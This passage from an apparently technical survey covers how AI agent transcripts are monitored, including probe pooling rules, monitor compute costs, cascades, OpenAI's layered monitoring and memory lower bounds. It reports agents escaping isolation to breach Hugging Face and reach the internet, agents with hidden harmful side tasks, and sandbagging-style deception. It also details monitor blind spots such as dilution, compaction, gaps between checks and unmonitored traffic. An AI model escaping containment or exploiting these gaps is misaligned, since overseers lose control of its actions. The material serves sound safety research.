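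An attention classifier can work with a much smaller θ. Barnfield and colleagues prove that its error can go to zero if θ stays above √(2 ln L) by some constant factor. The largest of L independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln L), so a harmful token that exceeds this level stands out from even the most extreme noise, and attention can concentrate on it.

For one harmful token, the difference is large even at moderate lengths:

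| Length of text (tokens) | θ for averaging to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 | √(2 ln L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 | 3.7 |
| 500,000 | 2,121 | 5.1 |

At a ratio of 3, averaging would still have an error of about 7% if half the texts were harmful. The last column gives only a sense of scale, because the theorem applies in the limit of very long texts.

This advantage depends on the softmax. When Barnfield and colleagues replaced it with a function that weighs each token independently, the required signal strength returned to order √L. Each harmless token then keeps some weight, however strong the harmful one is, and these small contributions add up.

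This result differs from the toy example, where softmax attention failed, because the theorem assumes the best possible parameters for each length. Attention can therefore become sharper as texts grow, whereas the gap in r stays at 5 in the toy example. A probe trained on short prompts has the same limitation, because its training did not require attention sharp enough for a million tokens. Barnfield and colleagues also study how an attention classifier learns, but they use the same length in training and testing.

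Real activations also differ from the random noise assumed in the theory. Neighbouring tokens have related vectors, and harmless security work can produce vectors close to those of an attack, so the highest-scoring harmless token may score far above √(2 ln L). The theory is stronger evidence against using the mean than for any particular alternative.

A test on real model output supports the same conclusion about the mean. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect false statements in the answers of several language models. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers could be up to 256 tokens long, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. The main weakness of the maximum is that longer harmless answers may cross a fixed threshold more often, and AUROC does not show whether they did here.

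### Google DeepMind's test at nearly a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the largest published comparison of pooling rules on long inputs. They built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

The researchers trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made these by adding whole code repositories to a harmless coding question or a harmful request. They put the harmful requests before all the code, after all of it, or just before the last repository.

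They set each probe's threshold on short prompts held out from training, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary traffic. They also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on these held-out prompts. The table shows a selection of their results, including three Gemini models that received the same prompts as text with an instruction to classify them:

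| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average (linear probe) | 11% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Softmax attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Softmax attention in training, maximum in use | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Maximum per head | 15% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 10% | 0% | 82% |
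| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Softmax attention, long prompts in training | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |

The pattern closely matches the toy example. The mean caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of long ones, barely above the rate at which it flagged harmless long prompts. The moving average and the maximum rules caught nearly all long attacks but flagged far more harmless prompts. Only rolling attention kept both missed attacks and false alarms low without long prompts in training.

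In Kramár and colleagues' results, softmax attention missed 88% of the attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts. When they repeated the analysis with a smaller penalty for misses, it missed 92% and again raised no false alarms. These figures do not fit their explanation that softmax attention flags too many long prompts, a problem they introduce the maximum to fix. The probe that did flag too many was trained with softmax attention and then used with the maximum, and it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also write that the maximum prevents dilution, which does agree with the results.

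The repeated analysis also suggests that much of the over-firing comes from the threshold. With the smaller penalty for misses, the procedure chose stricter settings, and that type of probe's false alarm rate on long prompts fell from 44% to 4%. It still missed only 2% of long attacks, so it could tell most of them from harmless long prompts. However, its miss rate on short attacks rose from 8% to 24%. A separate threshold for long inputs might avoid this trade-off. Part of the change in these rates may also come from the choice of a different starting point. The false alarm rate of the probe with 20 heads fell from 82% but was still 23%.

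#### Why two prompted models held up

Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro did not miss a larger share of long attacks than of short ones, which is surprising given Martin and Roger's results. Flash Lite, a smaller model, fits those results better. It missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones.

The position of the attacks may explain part of the difference. Many requests were at the start or end of the prompt, where language models tend to detect things best, and none was deliberately placed in the middle. A request for help with a cyberattack also stands out more in a code repository than one harmful shell command does among hundreds of ordinary ones. The long and short prompts also used different requests, so the two columns do not isolate the effect of length. The result shows that a frontier model can find an obvious request among 900,000 tokens of code, which is a much easier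 task than monitoring an agent.

The small differences among the best performers deserve little weight, unlike the gap between miss rates of 3% and 88%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, in which case the selected probe's 3% would be seven misses and Flash's 6% would be fourteen. Kramár and colleagues say that the uncertainty is too large to recommend a single type of probe.

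### Training on long inputs

Softmax attention can work at this length if the training data include long prompts. The probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. These results match what the theory predicts for a classifier whose parameters suit the length.

This training took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts alone. The probe is small, but the activations it trains on are large. If each token's activation vector has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each (a hypothetical but realistic size), the activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes for a single layer. The full set did not fit into the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers wrote special software to move activations in and out during training.

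Rolling attention reached almost the same result when trained on short prompts, because its window is ten tokens long whatever the length of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. The search started from softmax attention and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs they took from it used a form of the maximum. The later one missed 5% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. However, the search had used some long prompts to compare designs, so the result did not come from short prompts alone.

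### Constant memory during a session

A probe that runs while an agent works has to update its score with every token. Softmax attention appears to require all earlier tokens, since each new one changes every weight. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs only two stored numbers, the current average A and the sum of the weights so far, Z. When a token with scores s and r arrives, the probe computes

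Z′ = Z + exp(r)

A′ = A + (exp(r) / Z′)(s − A)

and can then discard the token. (In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, because Z itself could become too large for the computer to represent.) The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the memory does not grow at all. This works because the probe compares every token with the same learned vector. In a transformer, each token brings a new query, which is why the model has to keep its KV cache.

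In the toy example, after nine neutral tokens Z is 9 and A is 0. The harmful token raises Z to about 157 and A to 9.4. If the same token arrives after 249,999 neutral ones, it raises A to only 0.006. Checking the score after every token therefore helps softmax attention only when the harmful token comes early. Rolling attention needs slightly more memory to store the last ten tokens and the highest window score so far, but its score does not depend on how many tokens came before.

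### From prompts to agents

Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on what users send to a model. They did not study whether a probe can flag a session partway through, and they leave probes on the model's own output to future work. In an agent transcript, the harm usually comes from what the agent does, and a harmful command may look like the ones around it.

Linked violations are a more basic problem, because a pooling rule combines scores but cannot compare one passage with another. In the running example, a probe can recognise the database command as a violation only if the activations at that command already reflect the developer's instruction, almost 450,000 tokens earlier. Whether they do depends on the agent's own model, whose attention also suffers from dilution. If the agent has lost track of the instruction, its activations may contain no sign of a violation. This suggests that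 probes should be better at catching deliberate violations than those caused by forgetting a rule.

The closest evidence in the Gemini tests comes from conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks, compared with 9% of attacks made in a single short prompt. Prompted Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The probes were trained on just 41 multi-turn attacks, so these rates might improve with more examples.

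#### Asking the agent a question

One way to avoid pooling over a long transcript is to ask the model a question about it, so that the model combines the evidence itself. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested this on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After every tool call, they added a question to the agent's context, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". The probe read only the activations for this exchange, and its score was the difference between its outputs for the two answers. They had trained the probe on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false.

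The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of simulated agent tasks. The best language-model monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The margin is small, but the probes take far less compute to run. Some strong monitors, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were missing from at least part of the comparison because they blocked too many of the requests.

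The question puts the probe's reading point right after the action, where recent text is easiest to use, much like the reminders that Martin and Roger inserted. General questions led to false alarms in BashArena's long sessions, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. The agents' instructions included that task, so the agents had the information needed to recognise their own deception. An agent that had forgotten the ban on touching the database would not be lying when it answered "No", so the probe would have no deception to detect.

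#### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few cases at any threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Gao (2026) examined a probe in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that read an agent's activations just after the agent received a malicious instruction in a tool's output, and predicted whether the agent would obey. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the AgentDojo benchmark. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

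Thresholds also transferred poorly to new cases. Two related monitors had thresholds intended for 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. This measure is stricter than a rate per attempt, because each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted. Gao considers the test too small for firm conclusions, but the failure suggests that probes should not be judged by AUROC alone. On two other tasks, monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting, despite AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94.

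#### Drift that builds up over a session

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how far each new message or tool result moved the agent's activations in a direction associated with harm, then added up these shifts over the session instead of averaging them. The aim was to catch attacks in which each step looks permissible.

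Harmless steps also move the activations a little in that direction. If each contributed 0.01, a thousand of them would add up to 10, as much as the harmful token in the toy example. On the benchmark ASEval, which mixes malicious instructions into ordinary sessions, the simple sum caught only 7% to 40% of attacks, depending on which model the agent used.

Wang and colleagues then corrected the harm direction by removing the average harmless shift and the main ways in which harmless shifts vary. Much of what they removed reflected the position in the session and which tool had replied. The corrected sum caught 60% to 85% of attacks and flagged no harmless sessions. On a second benchmark, where every turn advances the attack, it caught all attacks but flagged 12% of harmless sessions on average.

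In ASEval, about a quarter of the steps in an attacked session showed some sign of the attack. The credentials upload in the running example is one step among hundreds, so any drift left after the correction would have much longer to build up around it. There appears to be no published test of a probe on agent transcripts of 500,000 tokens.

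## What it costs to read every transcript

Unlike a probe, a monitor that runs on a separate model has to read the transcript again. A transcript 50 times as long can take 260 times as much computation. The computation required limits how often developers can run a strong monitor and on how many transcripts.

### Computation for one reading

As a model reads, it multiplies each token's vectors by its weights and compares the token with earlier ones through attention. In a model with N parameters, the multiplication by weights takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the attention cost as 4 × layers × width × s for a token that attends to s tokens, where the width is the length of the vector that the model keeps for each token. Over a text of L tokens, s averages about L/2, so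 a complete reading takes about

2NL + 2 × layers × width × L²

operations. Meta's open model Llama-3-70B has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The first term is then 140 billion × L, and the second is about 1.31 million × L². They are equal at about 107,000 tokens. At one million tokens, attention costs about nine times as much as the rest.

| Length (tokens) | Operations for the weights (quadrillions) | Operations for attention (quadrillions) | Total (quadrillions) | KV cache |
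|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 GB |
| 100,000 | 14 | 13 | 27 | 33 GB |
| 500,000 | 70 | 328 | 398 | 164 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 1,311 | 1,451 | 328 GB |

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do at most about 990 trillion of these operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need almost seven minutes for the 500,000-token session in the running example and 24 minutes for a million tokens. In real systems, each chip runs below its maximum speed, but many chips share the work.

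Chunking avoids most of the computation for attention. If the monitor reads the session as 100 separate chunks of 5,000 tokens, the weights still take 70 quadrillion operations, but attention takes only about 3 quadrillion. The total is less than a fifth of the computation for reading the whole session at once, not counting the instructions that the monitor must reread with each chunk.

These figures only illustrate the scale, because the leading developers do not publish the dimensions of their models. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the first term but not the second, so attention becomes the larger term at a shorter transcript length.

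### Memory

The KV cache takes up

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × L

bytes, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3-70B has 8 KV heads of dimension 128 and stores each number in 2 bytes, which comes to 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 GB for a million tokens. That is more than four H100s can hold, at 80 GB each, and the model's weights need another 140 GB. The cache would be eight times as large if the model did not let groups of eight query heads share one KV head.

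All six models that Singh compares date from 2023 or 2024. DeepSeek-V2, which has the smallest cache, stores a compressed vector of 576 numbers per layer for each token instead of full keys and values. With 60 layers and 2 bytes per number, it needs 69,120 bytes per token. The cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, reaching 69 GB for a million tokens.

The size of the cache also affects how long a monitor takes to reason. For every token it writes, the hardware has to read the weights and the whole cache from memory. At 500,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B would have to read about 304 GB for each new token. One of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with a memory speed of 8 terabytes per second, would need at least 38 milliseconds for this, or 76 seconds for 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The same chip would need about three minutes to read the transcript at its maximum arithmetic speed. (The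 model and its cache would need the memory of two such chips, which would roughly halve both times.)

Those 2,000 reasoning tokens account for less than 1% of the operations, yet generating them takes almost half as long as reading the transcript. A cost estimate that counts only operations therefore understates the cost of reasoning. Serving many sessions at once helps only partly, because the sessions can share each load of the model's weights from memory but each needs its own cache.

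### Repeated checks

Checking a session while it runs improves detection because the monitor judges actions when they are still recent. Suppose the monitor checks at k evenly spaced points and rereads everything from the start each time. It then reads L/k tokens at the first check, 2L/k at the second, and so on up to L, for a total of

L(k + 1)/2

tokens. For 500,000 tokens and 100 checks, this is about 25 million tokens, or 50 times the length of the transcript. The number of operations rises somewhat less, by a factor of about 37, because the earlier readings are shorter and so need less attention per token.

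Rereading the transcript after every tool call would use far more tokens. For a session with 1,438 calls, the threshold for the longest 1% in Zhu and colleagues' logs, it would take about as many tokens as 720 readings of the complete transcript.

If the provider caches everything the agent has already read, the agent's model processes each token about once. A monitor of the same size that also reads each token once would roughly double the total computation. Kramár and colleagues also warn that a comparably capable monitor could double the cost. In the example with 100 checks, rereading from the start would take about 37 times as much computation as the agent's session.

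A developer could instead have the monitor read only the most recent 20,000 tokens at each check. One hundred checks would then total 2 million tokens, four times the length of the transcript. Attention takes little compute on inputs this short, but a check at the database command near token 450,000 would not include the instruction that forbids it.

### Reusing the cached prefix

A monitor can check the whole session without reprocessing earlier text if it saves its KV cache between checks. At each check, it processes only the text the agent has added since the last one, followed by a question such as whether the session contains harmful actions. It then removes the question and answer from the cache, so the next check continues from the transcript alone.

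All 100 checks together then take about as much computation as one complete reading, plus the questions and answers. If each question has 500 tokens and each answer 100, they add about 12%. Exact reuse does not change the model's output, so detection should be the same as if the model reread the text for each check.

The monitor can reuse earlier processing only for the unchanged beginning of its input, so anything that changes between checks has to come at the end. If software goes back and adds a warning to an earlier step, the monitor must process everything from that step onwards again. The reminders that Martin and Roger placed after each tool call don't cause this problem as long as the software inserts them as the session grows and leaves them in place.

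Compaction also breaks the cache match for a monitor that reads only the agent's current context, because a summary replaces the earlier text. A monitor that reads the full log can keep its cache, but its input keeps growing and may eventually exceed the model's context limit.

A cache works only with the model that computed it, so a monitor can reuse the agent's cache only if it runs on the same model. If the monitor's prompt also starts with the same text as the agent's, the developer pays only for the question and answer. This is one reason asking the agent's model about its own session costs so little.

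Finally, the cache takes up memory for as long as the session lasts. A thousand simultaneous sessions averaging 250,000 tokens each would need about 82 terabytes with Llama-3-70B. An agent may also wait a long time for a user or a slow test, which would leave the cache sitting unused in expensive memory.

The provider can move an idle cache to ordinary computer memory and bring it back when the session resumes. Singh says a standard connection transfers about 64 GB per second, so the 164 GB cache for 500,000 tokens would return in less than three seconds, while one H100 would take almost seven minutes to recompute it. Moving the cache once per check therefore adds little delay, though moving it for each new token would be far too slow.

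### Cascades

Prefix reuse reduces the cost of reading a transcript many times, while a cascade reduces the number of transcripts that an expensive monitor has to read at all. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with an activation probe in front of a prompted language model. Two thresholds on the probe's score determine what happens to each input:

- At or below the lower threshold, the cascade treats the input as harmless.
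- Between the two thresholds, the language model decides.
- At or above the upper threshold, the cascade flags the input without asking the language model.

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more inputs to the language model, which raises the cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error combines the false positive and miss rates, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic.

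The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from Flash. If the inputs sent to Flash were of average length, the cascade must have sent it about 2% of the traffic to cost one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. In what appears to be a different setting, the cascade sent 8% to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide.

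A cascade can outperform its more expensive monitor because the two monitors make different errors. When the probe was very confident, its classification was apparently more reliable than Flash's would have been. However, the inputs were prompts about cyberattacks, and a probe's most confident classifications may be less reliable on agent transcripts.

The lower threshold limits recall, because harmful transcripts that score below it never reach the language model. Anthropic's two-stage monitor for Claude Code has the same limit, so its second check could lower the false positive rate but could only raise the miss rate.

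Long transcripts can also make a cascade's share of the computation much larger than the share of transcripts it forwards. Suppose a developer has 90 transcripts of 10,000 tokens and 10 of 500,000. The probe forwards 1% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, because long transcripts contain more tokens that could score high by chance. On average, the cascade forwards 2.9 of the 100 transcripts, but with a monitor the size of Llama-3-70B, reading them takes about 19% of the computation needed to read all 100. Estimating the savings in computation requires the lengths of the forwarded transcripts as well as their number.

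### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer cascade. The summary below draws on accounts of the post by the Indian business news outlet NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, whose report is titled *OpenAI*.

| Layer | Monitor | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The internal activations of the agent's model |
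| 1 | Reviewer model | The recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted |
| 2 | Investigating agent | The agent's full history, including earlier context windows; it can also run code in an isolated environment |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work only | The transcript together with network logs, other system records and information from past incidents |

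OpenAI set the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

A sample of this size does little for recall. If the probes missed 20% of harmful cases, the sample would contain only a twentieth of those, or 1% of all harmful cases. The sample is more useful for discovering that the probes have a blind spot. If they missed 40 harmful cases in a month, the sample would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one, although the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

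#### Traffic that skips the probes

Two kinds of traffic go straight to the reviewer model: internal use of the coding agent Codex, and reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for the results. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which probably means they would flag too much of this traffic to save any work. If so, a cascade saves least on long-running agents, whose transcripts are also the most expensive to read.

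For this traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up context. Checking when the agent summarises makes sense because the original text is still in its context at that point. This schedule leaves long gaps between checks if an agent works for hours within one turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier monitor for its coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session only after it had ended. Under the new schedule, the reviewer may have to process much of the same context several times per session unless it reuses its cache.

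The investigating agent can search the full history, which should help with linked violations, but for this traffic it searches only after the reviewer has flagged something. In the running example, compaction might have replaced the ban on touching the production database with a vague summary. The reviewer, which gets the same context as the monitored agent, might then classify the database command as ordinary, and the investigating agent would never search for the original instruction.

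#### The Hugging Face replay

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI reports that OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the evaluations where the incident began.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

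The replay is good evidence that the monitors can recognise this incident, but weaker evidence that they can recognise others, because OpenAI expanded the system after its engineers knew what had happened. OpenAI also ran the test itself and has published no independent validation. A replay cannot show how quickly people would have responded, or whether the agents would have changed their behaviour after an intervention.

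In September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. The incident shows that monitoring can work on a live training run, but one success doesn't show how many incidents the monitors miss.

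### The overhead in practice

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. The company says it will not bill customers for this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says the figure is an estimated share of the inference compute being monitored (the computation used to run the models) and that the overhead varies.

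A monitor as large as the agent's model would add about 100% to the cost if it read every transcript once. OpenAI's system therefore seems to cost about a fifth as much on average, presumably because its more expensive monitors read only part of the traffic or because some of them are cheaper than the agent's model. The figure for OpenAI's system dates from August, when the system passed concerns from the probes to automated investigators, and may not apply to the version OpenAI described in October. Traffic that goes straight to a reviewer model probably costs much more than average to monitor.

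Other developers' figures cover different parts of the cost of monitoring. Anthropic's estimate of roughly 0.1% covers only its probes and excludes any model that reads the transcript as text. Google DeepMind's cascade costs one-fiftieth of what Flash would cost as a monitor, but that figure doesn't show how much the cascade adds to the cost of running Gemini.

A cheaper monitor may also catch fewer cases. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The company acknowledges that part of the difference came from optimising the monitoring prompt for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how much recall the extra computation adds.

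Reading every transcript also slows the agent down if it has to wait for the result. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code checks actions before they run, so a slow check delays the work. OpenAI monitors its training runs asynchronously, so training continues during an investigation. Taking longer to read a transcript then doesn't delay the training run, but it gives a harmful action more time to take effect.

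False alarms also take up responders' time. Where paging is switched on, OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, but false alarms keep the company from paging staff around the clock for all work. As of the October post, only alerts from training of its most advanced models could page staff at night. Internal Codex traffic triggered no pages, and other traffic triggered them only during working hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, so that containment would no longer depend on someone being awake.

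## How much memory and time a complete reading must take

Caches and cascades reduce the computation that monitoring needs, but there are mathematical limits on how little memory and time a complete reading can take. To detect some violations, a monitor that reads the transcript once needs memory that grows with the number of facts in the transcript. To detect others, the computation probably has to grow with the square of the number of events. These results concern the hardest inputs, so their relevance to monitoring depends on what real sessions contain.

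### Patterns that need little memory

A one-pass monitor reads the transcript once, in order, and keeps only what is in its working memory. Suppose it looks for a fixed local pattern of at most 200 tokens, such as a command that sends a credentials file to an outside address. For a transcript of any length, it needs to keep only the last 200 tokens and one bit that records whether the pattern has occurred. The rolling-attention probe needs only constant memory for the same reason.

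Some linked violations take just as little memory to detect. If the monitor's developer expects users to forbid changes to a production database, one bit can record whether such a ban is in force. Memory becomes a problem when the transcript contains many facts and the monitor cannot predict which will matter later.

### The INDEX problem

Computer scientists study this difficulty through a two-person problem called INDEX. Alice holds a string of n bits, and Bob holds a position i in that string. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing i, and Bob must then name the i-th bit.

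If Bob must always be right, the message needs n bits. With fewer bits there are fewer possible messages than strings, so at least two different strings produce the same message. Those strings differ at some position, and if Bob holds that position, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

Allowing errors does not help much. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, include a proof for the case where Bob only has to be right with a probability of 2/3. Alice's string is random, so Bob starts with one bit of uncertainty about each position. If he errs with probability p, the message leaves him with at most

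H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of uncertainty about it. For p = 1/3 this is 0.918, so the message must have conveyed at least 0.082 bits of information about every position. The bits of the string are independent, so these amounts add up, and the message needs at least 0.082n bits in total.

This also limits one-pass algorithms. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) describes the standard argument. Alice runs the algorithm on the first part of the input and sends Bob the contents of its memory. Bob uses them to continue running the algorithm on the rest of the input, which depends on his position. If the algorithm gives the right answer, its memory has served as Alice's message, so it must be at least as large as the message Bob needs.

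### A list of a million permissions

Applying INDEX to the following hypothetical case is an inference. A session opens with a list showing whether the agent may change each of one million files, and the permissions follow no pattern. Much later, the agent changes one file, and the monitor must decide whether that was allowed. The list could fit into the 500,000-token session if the user wrote it compactly, for example as 250,000 hexadecimal characters that each cover four files.

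The case matches a version of INDEX in *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026), where Alice holds a set and Bob must decide whether a particular item belongs to it. Here the set consists of the files that the agent may change. The formula above gives the minimum memory for a one-pass monitor:

| Probability of a correct verdict | Minimum memory (bits) | Minimum memory (kilobytes) |
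|---|---|---|
| 67% | 82,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 531,000 | 66 |
| 99% | 919,000 | 115 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 125 |

The difficulty holds for random lists, not only for a few specially chosen ones. *Unit Interval Selection in Random Order Streams* (2026) notes that INDEX needs a message of order n bits even when the string and the position are uniformly random.

For current models, 125 kilobytes is very little. Llama-3-70B's KV cache uses about 328 kilobytes for a single token, which is more than the complete list needs. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that a transformer with a full cache must fail at this task. If such a monitor misses the violation, the cause is more likely to be dilution or an error of judgement than a lack of memory. Even a fixed-state model with 10 megabytes of memory could in principle store permissions for 80 million files, though it would fail on some longer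 list.

The bound matters more for short written summaries, such as the 512-token memory of the monitor MAGE. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 128,000, such a summary can hold at most about 8,700 bits. A monitor with only this summary could judge a random file correctly at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The memory needed for attention

Haris and Onak used INDEX to prove a limit on how far any method can compress the KV cache. Their theorem concerns one attention head, which receives a query, a key and a value for each token, each consisting of d numbers. An algorithm must output the head's result after every token, with a success probability of at least 90%. After n tokens, it needs memory of at least the order of

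d × min(n, eᵈ)

bits. Once d is of order log n or larger, this is n × d, which grows in the same way as the KV cache itself. The limit still holds if the algorithm may be wrong by a fixed percentage below 100%.

In the proof, Alice holds a table of n × d bits and uses each row as a value vector. She and Bob have agreed beforehand on n keys of length about one that are nearly perpendicular to each other. That many keys can fit in a space whose dimension is of order log n, which explains the condition on d. Alice runs the attention algorithm on her n tokens and sends Bob the contents of its memory. To read row i, Bob adds one more token, whose query is the i-th key multiplied by a large number C.

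Suppose each key's dot product with itself is at least 0.9 and its dot product with any other key is at most 0.1. With C = 2 ln n / 0.8, the i-th token scores at least 2 ln n higher than any other, so it gets at least n² times as much weight. For 500,000 tokens, all the others together receive at most about 1/500,000 of the attention. The output is then almost exactly the row Bob wants. Since he could have read any row this way, the memory must have contained information about the whole table.

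In this example, the gap D from the dilution formula is about 26, so dilution has no effect. A monitor must both store evidence and attend to it, which are separate problems.

The theorem describes how memory grows and does not give a figure for a particular model. With dot products of at most 0.1, the proof requires d to be at least about 17,500 for 500,000 tokens, whereas an attention head in Llama-3-70B has a d of 128. A sharper proof might cover smaller values of d. The theorem also concerns computing attention accurately, which a monitor may not need to do to reach the right verdict.

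#### Exceptions

If d grows more slowly than log n, the minimum memory is of order d × eᵈ bits, regardless of the text's length. A space with few dimensions has room for only a limited number of clearly different keys, so an algorithm can group similar keys and store much less about each group. Haris and Onak show that an existing algorithm, SubGen, comes close to this minimum if the key and query vectors are not too long. For d = 5, eᵈ is about 148. For d = 128, it is about 4 × 10⁵⁵, far larger than any transcript, so this exception does not help with heads of ordinary size.

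Sparse attention, where a few tokens receive nearly all the weight, does not remove the need for this memory. The proof already uses an extremely sparse case, in which a single token receives almost all the weight. The algorithm still has to keep every row because it cannot determine in advance which token that will be.

If the head compares each query only with the last W keys, memory stays of order d × W however long the text is. In Haris and Onak's version, older values still contribute to the output with equal weights, and the algorithm estimates their contribution from a random sample. This preserves an average of the old text but cannot single out one instruction, such as the developer's ban in the running example.

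Restricting the queries can also help. *Nearly Optimal Attention Coresets* (2026) confirms that no compression is possible without some constraint, but constructs a small set of key-value pairs that works for every query vector up to a maximum length ρ. The size of this set nearly matches a lower bound that is proportional to √d × e^ρ / ε, where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of tokens.

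However, limiting the queries, which allows this kind of compression, also limits how well a head can pick out evidence. If the keys have a length of at most one, no token can score more than 2ρ higher than another. For a fixed ρ, the dilution formula implies that a short needle's share of the attention goes to zero as the text grows.

Earlier algorithms for attention needed more memory for more precise results, but the earlier lower bounds on memory did not increase with precision. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) nearly closes this gap with new bounds.

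### The time needed to find a bad pair

The limits on memory do not depend on any unproven assumption. Most of the limits on time do.

Suppose an agent creates n user accounts during a long session, and company policy says that no two accounts may together have access to every system. A monitor can describe each account by a row of bits, with a 1 for each system that the account cannot open:

| Account | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
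|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two accounts violate the policy if no system has a 1 in both rows. A and B violate it because each can open whatever the other cannot. A and C are allowed because neither can open system 1, and B and C are allowed because neither can open system 2.

Two rows are orthogonal if no column has a 1 in both, and deciding whether such a pair exists is the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Checking all n(n − 1)/2 pairs takes time proportional to n². The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that no algorithm is substantially faster: for every ε > 0, there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in time n^(2−ε) when the rows have c × log n bits.

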